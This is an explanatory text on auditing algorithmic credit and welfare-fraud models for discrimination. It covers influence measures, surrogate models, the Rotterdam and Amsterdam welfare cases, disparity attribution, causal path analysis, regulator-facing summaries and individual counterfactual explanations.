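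If all the lender's applicants had an income of 3.5, it would approve 35% of them. It would approve 50% at an income of 4, and 85% at either 5.5 or 6. Raising everyone's income from 5.5 to 6 adds a point to every score but takes nobody over the threshold, so an auditor looking only at scores would miss that the decisions stay the same.

A partial dependence curve can also hide opposite effects because it averages over people. If having children raised women's risk scores and lowered men's by the same amount, the curve would be flat for a population with equal numbers of women and men. Auditors can check for this with an individual conditional expectation plot, which shows a separate line for each person instead of the average of those lines.

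Partial dependence has the same weakness as shuffling, since it can assign an income of €100,000 to everyone, including people whose age or job makes that implausible. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrated this with two inputs that were nearly always equal. The curves for a decision tree fitted to these data were far from the true effects, because the calculation relied on combinations absent from the training data. Averaging the results only for people who have each value avoids such combinations, but it mixes in the effects of other characteristics associated with that value.

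Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, changes each person's input only slightly:

1. Divide the input's range into short intervals, such as incomes from €35,000 to €40,000.
2. Score each person in an interval twice, once with the input at the bottom of the interval and once at the top, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest to get a curve.

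Because the changes are small, the altered records still describe realistic people. Comparing each person with herself cancels out the effects of her other inputs. In the lender's case, every applicant in that income interval would gain one point, so the curve would correctly rise by one. The method is also fast, because it needs only two scores per person, however many points are plotted on the curve.

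However, the analyst has to choose the intervals, and the ICO warns that estimates become unstable if they are very narrow and lose detail if they are very wide. The advantage also disappears for a yes-or-no input such as the listed district, which can only switch from one value to the other. Zhu and Apley have since turned accumulated local effects into an importance score, which they found more reliable than shuffling or Shapley values when correlations were strong. Most of the evidence for this so far comes from their own examples.

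### Imitating the model with a simpler one

A surrogate is a small model fitted to a large model's outputs. The usual fitting procedure minimizes the average squared difference between the two models' scores. R² measures how much of the variation in the large model's scores the surrogate reproduces, with 1 meaning all of it.

A surrogate can match most of a model's decisions and still omit the factor the auditor is looking for. Suppose an auditor summarises the lender's model as "approve anyone with seven years in the job or an income of at least 5.5". This rule matches 86% of the model's decisions without mentioning the district. But it matches 97.5% of decisions for group A and only 75% for group B, the group the auditor is most worried about.

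Adding detail to a surrogate improves its fit but makes it harder to read. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra use only query access to audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The surrogates it wrote had an average R² of 0.976, but half had 128 terms or more. A human analyst's design with 42 terms reached 0.959, though few people could take in even that many terms at a glance.

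Liu and Yang had also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor that worked in reverse. GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that the researchers could check failed their test, mostly because the effects were too small. A script they had written specifically for these kinds of flaw found all 24. A language model may help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor would still have to check each suggestion by querying the audited model.

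Surrogates are especially useful to outsiders because they can work without query access. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs only past cases with their scores and outcomes. The auditor fits one readable model to the scores and another of the same type to the outcomes. Differences between the two models show where the scores depart from the actual outcomes.

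Tan and colleagues first tried this on models they already knew something about. The Chicago police released 16 inputs and said their risk score used only eight of them. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. For COMPAS, the surrogate assigned Black defendants a higher risk than their recorded reoffending justified, and white defendants a lower one.

The surrogate's results do not prove that COMPAS uses race. If the data lack an input that a model uses, a surrogate can attribute that input's effect to a correlated input in the data. Tan and colleagues developed a test for missing inputs that checks whether the two readable models tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The test suggested that the COMPAS data were missing at least one important input.

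### Changing one input for everyone

The controlled change test is narrower. It measures how the system's results would differ if everyone had one value of an input rather than another. The auditor makes two copies of the data, gives everyone the first value in one copy and the second value in the other, and compares the results. The lender would approve 75% of applicants if everyone were outside the listed districts and 37.5% if everyone were inside them.

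Among real applicants, the lender approves 75% of those outside the listed districts and 29% of those inside. This gap is wider than the one in the controlled test because people in listed districts also earn less on average. The controlled test separates the effect of the district rule from the effect of income.

The test needs only query access and a realistic set of cases, and a judge can follow it without knowing any statistics. In effect, it compares two points on a partial dependence curve, so, like the curve, it can produce combinations of inputs that no real person could have. To avoid this, the auditor has to change linked inputs together.

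### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Investigative journalists applied this test to all the inputs of a model that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city investigated roughly the 1,000 recipients with the highest scores. Some investigations involved home visits, and people could lose benefits or face large repayment demands over small mistakes.

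Getting the files took nearly two years. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the journalists sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also supplied a list of inputs, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook, and handed over the model when it faced possible court action.

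Rotterdam was the most cooperative city the journalists found, but it refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising each input instead. The file with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. These records became a crucial part of the journalists' evidence. The city confirmed that it had shared them by accident and later asked the journalists to delete them. Lighthouse Reports judged the analysis to be in the public interest, so it used the records under restricted access and planned to delete them after publication.

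The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was a gradient boosting machine of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions and each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. There were too many trees for anyone to work out what the model responded to by reading them.

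The journalists treated the top 10% of scores as "flagged", the cut-off in the city's own code. Their simple parity test compared real groups in the data:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

In words, a woman should be as likely as a man to get a score in the top 10%. Their controlled parity test required the same equality between people whose other inputs were identical:

P(flagged | woman, other inputs) = P(flagged | man, other inputs)

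The researchers used the controlled change test, scoring everyone once as a man and once as a woman. They found more than 130 cases in which one input depended on another. For example, anyone recorded as a parent had to have at least one child, so they changed both inputs together. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

| Characteristic | Simple comparison of real groups | Only this characteristic changed |
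|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women's average score was 0.01 higher | Women's average score was almost 0.02 higher, and the model flagged them 1.25 times as often |
| Age | Younger people had higher scores | Age moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559 |
| Parenthood | Parents' share of those flagged was almost 1.7 times their share of the data | Having one child raised the chance of a flag to 1.09 times the overall rate |
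| Dutch language requirement | The model flagged people who had not passed almost twice as often | It flagged them more than 1.5 times as often |

Parents' higher risk came mostly from inputs that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, being a woman raised the score, but other differences between women and men partly offset the increase. In the synthetic data, these differences more than offset it, so the simple comparison showed the model flagging men slightly more often, even though changing a person's sex to female still raised the score. An auditor with only the simple comparison could have missed the penalty for women.

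Testing inputs one at a time can understate their combined effect. About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin. When the journalists changed the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. They also built profiles that combined several characteristics, and the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

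Age had the greatest influence, scoring nearly three times as high as the next input on the city's own importance list. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. The model therefore relied largely on extrapolation for young people.

The finding on age is still just as relevant. Hooker and Mentch's objection is strongest when the test invents people who could never apply, and Lighthouse Reports accepts that some of its hypothetical people may have been unusual, such as people over 60 with young children. But many real 25-year-olds were on welfare in Rotterdam, and the model scored them even if it had learned little about people their age.

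Lighthouse Reports states two main limits. First, the journalists did not know which people in the data had committed fraud, so they could not compare the model's accuracy between groups or rule out that some groups it flagged more often did break the rules more often. Second, the data did not represent everyone on welfare. About half the people in it had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample. Scores and the cut-off were therefore higher in the data than in the wider population. The findings probably hold in direction for real recipients, but the exact multiples may differ.

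Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. Its code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups more than others, but the city confirmed it had not used the script.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on choosing welfare recipients for re-examination, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit considers a similar type of boosted model too complex because a city must be able to explain its selection at every stage. But it lists age among the criteria a city could use. Finding that an input has strong influence does not settle whether using it is acceptable.

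### A readable model in Amsterdam

Models readable by design make most of these measurements unnecessary. Amsterdam chose one, an explainable boosting machine, for Smart Check, a system that selected welfare applications for further investigation. Such a model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values:

total = starting value + curve for input 1 + curve for input 2 + … + adjustments for some pairs of inputs

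The model then converts the total into a risk score. An auditor can see each input's effect by looking at its curve, much as with the lender's formula. Changing an input from one value to another has the same effect on everyone's total, unless the model adjusts for that input in combination with another.

Smart Check had only 15 inputs, and none of them was sex, ethnic background or another protected characteristic. The designers knew that some inputs could still be proxies for these characteristics. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

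Amsterdam was also much more open than Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, showed how many inputs the model used and that the city had analysed it for bias.

To do this, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

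| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

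The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which staff had considered a Western applicant worth investigating or a non-Western applicant not worth investigating, and less weight to the reverse. This nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to close.

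According to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, people close to the project disagreed about whether to go ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was excited about the prospect of improving efficiency and removing bias. Hans de Zwart, a researcher the team had asked for advice, saw "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people.

Lighthouse Reports found that bias reappeared in the live pilot in mid-2023, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and the chance that one would find a problem barely changed, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations that uncovered more problems. Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

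The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, and it describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The model also completely replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the two could not be compared over the same months. The safest conclusion is that the equal treatment the city saw in its earlier test did not last.

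Amsterdam could read every curve in its model, but the curves did not show who would apply or how often the model would be wrong about them. The reweighted model gave nearly equal results for Western and non-Western applicants in one period, but a gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants appeared in another. The curves also did not show whether the past decisions used to train the model had been fair. Those decisions were caseworkers' judgments of which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation.

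## Explaining a difference between groups

An input contributes to a gap between groups only if the model's output depends on it and the groups differ on it. Measures of influence capture only the first condition, while disparity attribution depends on both.

### Dividing the lender's gap

In the lender example, group A's average score is 13.7 and group B's is 11.5. Because the formula is a sum, simple arithmetic is enough to divide the gap of 2.2 points:

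part of the gap due to an input = points per unit × (A's average − B's average)

Group A's average income is 0.5 units higher and each unit adds 2 points, so income accounts for 1.0 point of the difference. Living in a listed district deducts 3 points, and 10% of group A and 50% of group B live in one, so district accounts for 1.2 points. Years in the job accounts for none of the difference, because both groups average four years. This order is the reverse of the influence ranking, which put years in the job first and district last.

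Most models are not simple sums, so auditors usually start from Shapley values, which divide one person's score among that person's inputs:

part of the gap due to an input = its average contribution in A − its average contribution in B

The contributions keep their plus and minus signs, and the parts add up to the whole gap. For the lender's scores, this formula gives the same answer as the arithmetic above. It also works for decisions:

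| Input | Average effect on a score, ignoring sign | Part of the 2.2-point score gap | Part of the 22.5-point approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Listed district | 1.26 | 1.2 | 15 |

An auditor could also delete the district deduction and run the model again. The lender would then approve 75% of both groups, so by this test the district accounts for the entire approval gap. The district accounts for two-thirds of that gap by the Shapley formula, and for 55% of the gap in scores.

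All three figures are correct. Group B's lower incomes reduce its approvals only in combination with the deduction. Someone in group B with an income of 3.5 and seven years in the job scores 14 outside the listed districts and 11 inside them. With an income of 4, the same person would score 12 inside a listed district and get the loan. Deleting the deduction attributes cases like this entirely to the district, while the Shapley formula divides them between district and income. The deletion test is better for judging whether changing one rule would close the gap. Auditors should state which method they used to produce their figure.

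### Recent work on attribution

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, build on earlier proposals to explain unfairness with Shapley values. Their method can divide gaps in error rates, as well as in approvals, among a model's inputs, and it tests statistically whether an input's contribution differs between groups. They tried it on a standard set of census records used to predict income. According to most versions of the method, age and weekly working hours penalised women, and marital status penalised men.

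Two factors can contribute equally to a gap between groups but call for different remedies. Suppose income raises approval rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing its role would narrow the gap by lowering both groups' approval rates. If marital status raises men's approval rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would narrow the gap while raising women's rate.

Contributions can also cancel out. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) shows, for medical images, that a small gap in a model's outputs can hide large differences in what individual inputs contribute. If group B's members had spent 2.2 more years in their jobs on average, the lender's two groups would have equal average scores, but the district rule would still lower group B's average by 1.2 points. An auditor who checked only for an overall gap would miss the rule's effect.

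Unfairness is harder to divide among inputs when they are correlated. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) measures unfairness in the spread of scores as well as their averages. Even when the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, their separate contributions add up to the total unfairness only when the inputs are uncorrelated within each group. Otherwise some of the unfairness comes from pairs of inputs, and assigning it to either one is arbitrary.

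A single figure for the whole population can also hide where a gap arises. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) describes a system that searches for the subgroups in which a disparity is largest and for what contributes to it there. In the lender's case, that subgroup is the applicants in the listed districts, where the lender approves 50% of A and 25% of B. Outside those districts, it approves 75% of each group.

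### Testing for proxies

A proxy test checks whether an input carries information about a protected characteristic. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders do this. At most firms, a person first reads through the inputs, removes protected characteristics and checks that the rest have an intuitive link to creditworthiness. Analysts then look for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. One regulator described lenders sorting inputs into a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need further analysis, and a green list of inputs with a clear and defensible link to credit.

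Correlation can understate how well a feature predicts group membership. In the lender example, living in a listed district has a correlation of 0.44 with belonging to group B. The correlation for income is weaker, at −0.24, yet group membership can be predicted perfectly from income. Everyone with an income of 4 or 6 is in group A, and everyone with 3.5 or 5.5 is in group B. The lender's formula can't use this pattern because it adds the same number of points for each extra unit of income, but a more flexible model could learn to treat 5.5 and 6 very differently.

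Such a giveaway is an artifact of a small invented example, but in real data many weak clues can combine into a strong one. A more thorough test is to train a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the inputs together. If it predicts well, the inputs contain enough information for the scoring model to infer group membership.

An input can reveal a great deal about ethnicity but hardly affect anyone's score, so a proxy test does not show that the scoring model uses the input as a proxy for ethnicity. Proxy tests are therefore best for listing suspect inputs, which the auditor can then check with disparity attribution.

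### Separating causal paths

Attribution shows that the lender's district rule widens the gap, but not why more of group B lives in listed districts. Causal path analysis tries to answer questions of this kind by splitting a gap into three parts:

- The direct effect is the difference that the protected characteristic itself makes when nothing else changes.
- The indirect effect passes through things that the characteristic influences, such as education or income, which researchers call mediators.
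- The spurious effect arises because something else, such as age, is linked to both the characteristic and the result.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) states formal definitions, which it takes from work by Zhang and Bareinboim. For a change from group A to group B, they amount to:

direct effect = average result if people were in B but kept the mediators they would have in A − average result if they were in A

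indirect effect = average result if people were in A but had the mediators they would have in B − average result if they were in A

spurious effect = average result of B's real members if they were in A − average result of A's real members

To make the parts add up to the observed gap, analysts calculate the indirect effect in the opposite direction, from B to A, and subtract it.

The lender's formula ignores group membership, so the direct effect on scores is zero. Whether the rest of the gap is indirect or spurious depends on how it arose. If landlords' past discrimination pushed group B into the listed districts, the district's part of the gap is indirect. If group B is simply younger, and young people of every background rent there, that part is spurious. The lender's records could look the same in both cases.

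Splitting a gap this way can change how serious it looks. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) finds that the death rate in intensive care was only 0.4 percentage points higher for Indigenous patients than for other patients. But the indirect effect alone widened the gap by 2.7 points, while the spurious and direct effects narrowed it by 1.8 and 0.5 points. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in health survey data on diabetes. Differences in education, income, weight and exercise widened the disparity by 2.7 points, while the minority group's younger age reduced it by 5.2 points.

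These results depend on assumptions. The analyst has to draw a diagram of what causes what, and usually has to assume that the data include every important common cause. The term "direct effect" can also mislead. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) describes it as the disparity that would remain if both groups had identical backgrounds and the same mediators. In practice, the analysis can account only for recorded mediators, so its estimate of the direct effect includes the effects of any unrecorded ones.

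*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same census data as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues and finds a gap of about 19 percentage points between women and men in the probability of low income. About 16 of those points are direct. An employer's lawyer could fairly ask whether including a mediator missing from the census, such as years of unbroken employment, would reduce the direct part.

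If the assumptions are too weak to give one answer, partial identification methods calculate the range of answers that the data allow. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that observational data cannot establish whether a model's reasoning treats groups alike without causal assumptions. Auditors who rely on causal paths should publish their causal diagram, because anyone who rejects one of its arrows has grounds to reject the result.

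### A regulator who sees only a summary

A regulator may have to judge a complex model from a short description. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask in *Unpacking the Black Box* which description would serve the regulator best.

They model oversight as a game. The lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. The regulator can see only a summary of the lender's model, in the form of a linear regression of its scores on a few inputs. The game has two steps:

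1. The regulator decides what the regression's coefficients (the weights in the summary) must be.
2. The lender chooses any model, however complex, whose summary has those coefficients.

The lender's best response is to comply on everything that the summary covers and please itself on the rest:

final model = regulator's choice for the summarised inputs + lender's choice for everything else

In one example, a company oversees a hiring manager's screening model but sees only how the model treats college degrees. The manager can still have the model penalise gaps in a CV, which can disadvantage women if such gaps are more common among them.

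The choice of inputs for the summary therefore matters a great deal. A general explainer picks those that best summarise the model's average behaviour. A targeted explainer picks those that best capture what the regulator and lender disagree about. When the disagreement is over a gap between groups, the authors show that:

regulator's ideal score = lender's ideal score − penalty × (chance that someone with these inputs is in the majority − majority's share of all applicants)

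The size of the penalty depends on how much the regulator dislikes the gap and on the relative size of the groups. The two ideal scores differ only to the extent that a person's inputs reveal group membership. Therefore, the best inputs for the summary are those that predict group membership, even if they are poor predictors of repayment.

Suppose the invented lender's regulator could see only one input. A general explainer would select years in the job, which explains 57% of the variation in scores but none of the gap between groups. A targeted explainer would instead select the district, the best single predictor of group membership in a linear regression.

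### When simple models win

The regulator could instead require a model simple enough to read in full. That gives complete control, but it sacrifices accuracy, which the regulator also values. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove that a complex model with a constrained summary is better for the regulator if and only if:

the part of the disagreement that the summary misses < the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses

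A simple model is therefore the better choice when:

- a few inputs can reproduce the regulator's ideal model almost perfectly, so that simplicity costs little
- the regulator cares so much about the gap that even a small uncontrolled part of the model is unacceptable
- the disagreement runs through so many inputs that no short summary can capture it.

The last condition matters in a rights audit because, if hundreds of inputs each carry a little information about ethnicity, even the best five may leave much of the disparity hidden. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the population and has a definite view of how much accuracy to trade for a smaller gap, though few real regulators have stated such a view.

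### The test on credit records

The paper tested the theory on a sample of about 300,000 US credit files from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. It used 80% of the files to build models that predicted default within two years from 518 inputs, and the rest to measure the results. The files did not record ethnicity, so the paper inferred minority status from names and addresses. The complex models combined many decision trees, and each summary covered five inputs. The lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%.

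| Model chosen by the lender | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average scores | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five inputs | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 0.040 | 0.103 |

Both explainers beat the simple model on fairness and accuracy, and the targeted one nearly eliminated the approval gap. The two summaries shared only two inputs. The general explainer's summary contained mostly signs of past trouble with debt, such as the share of accounts on which a borrower had ever paid late, while the targeted explainer's included more signs of access to credit, such as the average limit on a borrower's cards.

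The gap in scores fell less sharply, by 60% with the targeted explainer, which was only slightly more than with the general one. The approval gap was close to zero at the 85% threshold, but the remaining difference in scores could produce a gap at another threshold, or in interest rates if the lender used scores to set them. A simple model that the regulator designed had a slightly smaller score gap, 0.035, but the highest prediction error, 0.114.

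The advantage of targeting also depends on the regulator's concern. In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession rather than fairness. The choice of explainer made little difference there, because both summaries drew on similar signs of credit risk.

### Testing the tools on the market

Lenders often buy their explanation tools from specialist companies. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of tests that the non-profit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers ran on tools from seven such companies and on open-source tools. The tools had to explain credit models the researchers had built, from a conventional regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. One task was to identify the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between minority and other applicants.

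The study judged the answers on three qualities. Fidelity, much the same as faithfulness, meant that the named inputs were related to the disparity. Consistency meant that different tools named the same inputs. Usability meant that the answers helped a lender build a fairer model.

To test fidelity, the researchers reweighted the data so that a named input had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the disparity again. Equalising the top three inputs for the boosted-tree model raised the impact ratio (the minority approval rate divided by the majority's) by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 10 points for three inputs chosen at random.

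Tools that combined an input's influence and its correlation with minority status beat the random choice in 83% to 98% of tests, depending on the measure. Tools that ignored influence, including one that looked only for inputs that predicted minority status, did so in 19% to 46%. These results support treating proxy tests as a first step.

In a second, harder fidelity test, the researchers changed all ten named inputs in a direction that should have helped minority applicants and left every other input alone. For the two most complex models, this improved the impact ratio in only 4% and 14% of cases. Comparing average scores gave better results, but they were still weaker than with reweighting. This is probably because reweighting the sample to balance one input also changes whatever is correlated with it. For example, a sample with equal numbers of bankruptcies in each group will also have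 more similar records of late payment. The named inputs thus identified clusters of related differences well, but changing only those inputs did not remove the differences.

The tools with the highest fidelity agreed on almost eight of the ten inputs for simple models and almost six for complex ones, while the worst tools agreed on fewer than one. Some disagreement was superficial, as when two tools selected slightly different measures of card debt, and grouping related inputs raised agreement by one or two inputs. But a single tool's lists for two similar models trained on the same data typically shared fewer than four of the ten inputs. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the drivers of a disparity in one model will also be the drivers in its replacement.

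### Removing inputs and searching for better models

For the usability test, the companies recommended fairer versions of the models. Some suggested dropping the inputs that their tools had identified as sources of the disparity, which has long been common practice among lenders. With the boosted-tree model, the best attempt reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the worst made it less accurate without reducing the disparity. Dropping inputs worked somewhat better with the simple models, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped inputs with others.

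Automated search did much better. One method, joint optimisation, makes fairness part of what the computer is trying to achieve:

training goal = smallest possible value of (prediction error + weight × disparity)

Raising the weight produces a series of models, each a little fairer than the last and usually a little less accurate. Adversarial debiasing adds a second model, which analyses the disparities in each new version and feeds the results back into training. In a third approach, developers try many combinations of inputs and settings without using data on group membership, and a separate team compares the results.

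The original boosted-tree models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. The fairest models from the three automated methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and approvals of other applicants by 2, 0 and 8. They also approved more people who went on to default, which harms borrowers as well as lenders. In the minority group, these false approvals rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. The improvements in fairness largely held on a second set of applicants with a higher share of minorities.

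The study has limits. The data provider concealed the meaning of many inputs, so the companies could not apply much knowledge of lending. The models had not gone through the repeated fairness testing that a bank would do. The researchers had no independent record of the true causes of the disparities, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks.

Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess worked on both studies, and the results are compatible because the studies used their lists of inputs differently. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, a short list of inputs nearly eliminated a gap, while in the FinRegLab study, acting on such a list mostly failed.

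A lender that drops an input and retrains its model is still training only for accuracy, so the new model will use any other inputs that carry the same information. If the invented lender deleted the district but started recording which branch each applicant visits, a retrained model could use the branch to reproduce much of the penalty. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) similarly suggests that automated methods probably did better because they take more inputs into account.

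Blattner, Nelson and Spiess kept all 518 inputs and constrained how the final scores related to five of them. This also detects substitutes for those inputs, at least in part. If the model penalised people in listed districts through their choice of branch, a summary based on district would still show lower scores there. The required coefficients came from a model trained to reduce the gap, so the targeted explainer imposed the results of an optimisation much like the automated searches. With the targeted explainer, the coefficient linking a higher card limit to predicted default changed from −0.040 to 0.008, so a low limit no longer counted against the borrower in the summary, although it remained in the data.

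An auditor can use disparity attribution to find where a gap comes from and a targeted summary to check whether a revised model still has it. The revised model itself comes from automated search.

### How far to search

In US law, someone who challenges a practice with a disparate impact can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. Finding such an alternative to a model is partly a technical problem, and success depends on how thorough the search is. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) observes that most researchers search among versions of one type of model, and recommends comparing different types as well. There are so many possible models that any search needs limits on time, cost and acceptable loss of accuracy, and there is no agreed standard for setting them.

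Black and colleagues found that lenders' searches vary widely, and that lenders had searched mainly because regulators inspected them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since finalised its rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact, so US lenders still face some legal risk if they do not search.

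Even the invented lender has more choices than keeping or dropping the district rule. It could make the deduction smaller:

| Deduction for a listed district | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 72.5% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 points | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.86 |
| 1 point | 75% | 62.5% | 0.83 |
| None | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |

Reducing the deduction by one point raises the ratio above four-fifths without reducing group A's approvals. Reducing it by another point lowers the ratio slightly, because only group A gains approvals. An auditor would need repayment records to tell how much accuracy each version loses. The refused applicant with 9 points would get the loan only if the lender abolished the rule, because a deduction of even one point would leave the score too low.

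## Individual explanations and what an auditor can build from them

The applicant who scored 9 can respond to the refusal in three ways. If the lender has recorded the wrong address, she can have it corrected, provided she knows which address it used. If the record is right, she can contest the decision, but she needs to know about the district rule and the lender's grounds for it. She can also try to qualify next time, if there is a change she is able to make. For any of these, she needs an explanation of her own case in words she understands.

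An explanation can serve one of these purposes but not the others. Advice to spend three more years in her job would help her plan, but would not help her spot a wrong address or challenge the district rule.

### Counterfactual explanations

Software usually produces a counterfactual explanation by looking for the smallest change that would have altered the result:

1. Start from the applicant's own inputs and the refusal.
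2. Rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.
3. Search the remaining changes for ones that lead to approval.
4. Report the smallest of these, or several different ones.

The applicant, who has an income of 5.5 and one year in her job, could have reached 12 points with three more years there, an income of 7 or an address outside the listed districts. To decide which change is smallest, the software has to compare years with euros and addresses. A common solution is to divide each change by the input's standard deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies between applicants. On that scale the job change is 1.0, the income change 1.5 and the address change 2.2, so the software would report the job change.

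A lender that told her only this would be telling the truth, because she would have got the loan with four years in the job. But she would not learn that she had lost three points because of her address, and she would have no reason to suspect a rule that mainly disadvantages group B. An ordinary technical setting can produce this result even if the lender did not mean to hide anything.

Reporting several changes helps, but an explanation that changes only one input at a time can still leave out an input that matters. Suppose an applicant with an income of 3.5, one year in the job and an address in a listed district scores 5. An address outside those districts would raise the score to 8, which is still a refusal, so the lender would tell the applicant to double their income or wait seven years and would not mention the address.

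A counterfactual explanation also describes the model as it was on the day of the decision. If the lender replaces the model, the first applicant could wait three years and still not qualify.

### Lists of main reasons

A list of main reasons, as in US refusal notices, shows which inputs lost the applicant the most points compared with a reference such as the average applicant. Shapley values can replace points for models that are not simple sums.

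The order of the reasons in a list depends on the reference, as the applicant's two possible notices showed. But a list can include inputs that would not have changed the result on their own. Compared with the average of all applicants, the applicant with 5 points lost 3 points for the job, 2.5 for income and 2.1 for the address, so a list of three reasons would reveal the district rule.

A list does not show how far the applicant was from approval or what changes would have been enough to get it. If there were only three inputs, the lender could give her all the values it used, the points for each, the threshold, and every change to a single input that would have led to approval. With hundreds of inputs, the lender has to choose what to tell her, and that choice determines what she can find out.

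### What legal experts made of them

Lawyers who specialise in data protection have tried out several of these methods. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts played an in-house legal adviser at a bank that had refused a customer a loan because a model rated the customer high-risk.

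Everyone saw a system-level explanation and two of three kinds of individual explanation. The tools DiCE and LORE produce counterfactual explanations, DiCE as altered versions of the customer's data and LORE as rules.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
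| System-level SHAP: inputs ranked by average contribution | 9 | No | No |
| Individual SHAP: each input's contribution to this result | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE: two similar customers whom the model would approve | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE: the rule behind the refusal and a rule for approval | 4 | Half said no, half were unsure | Opinions varied |

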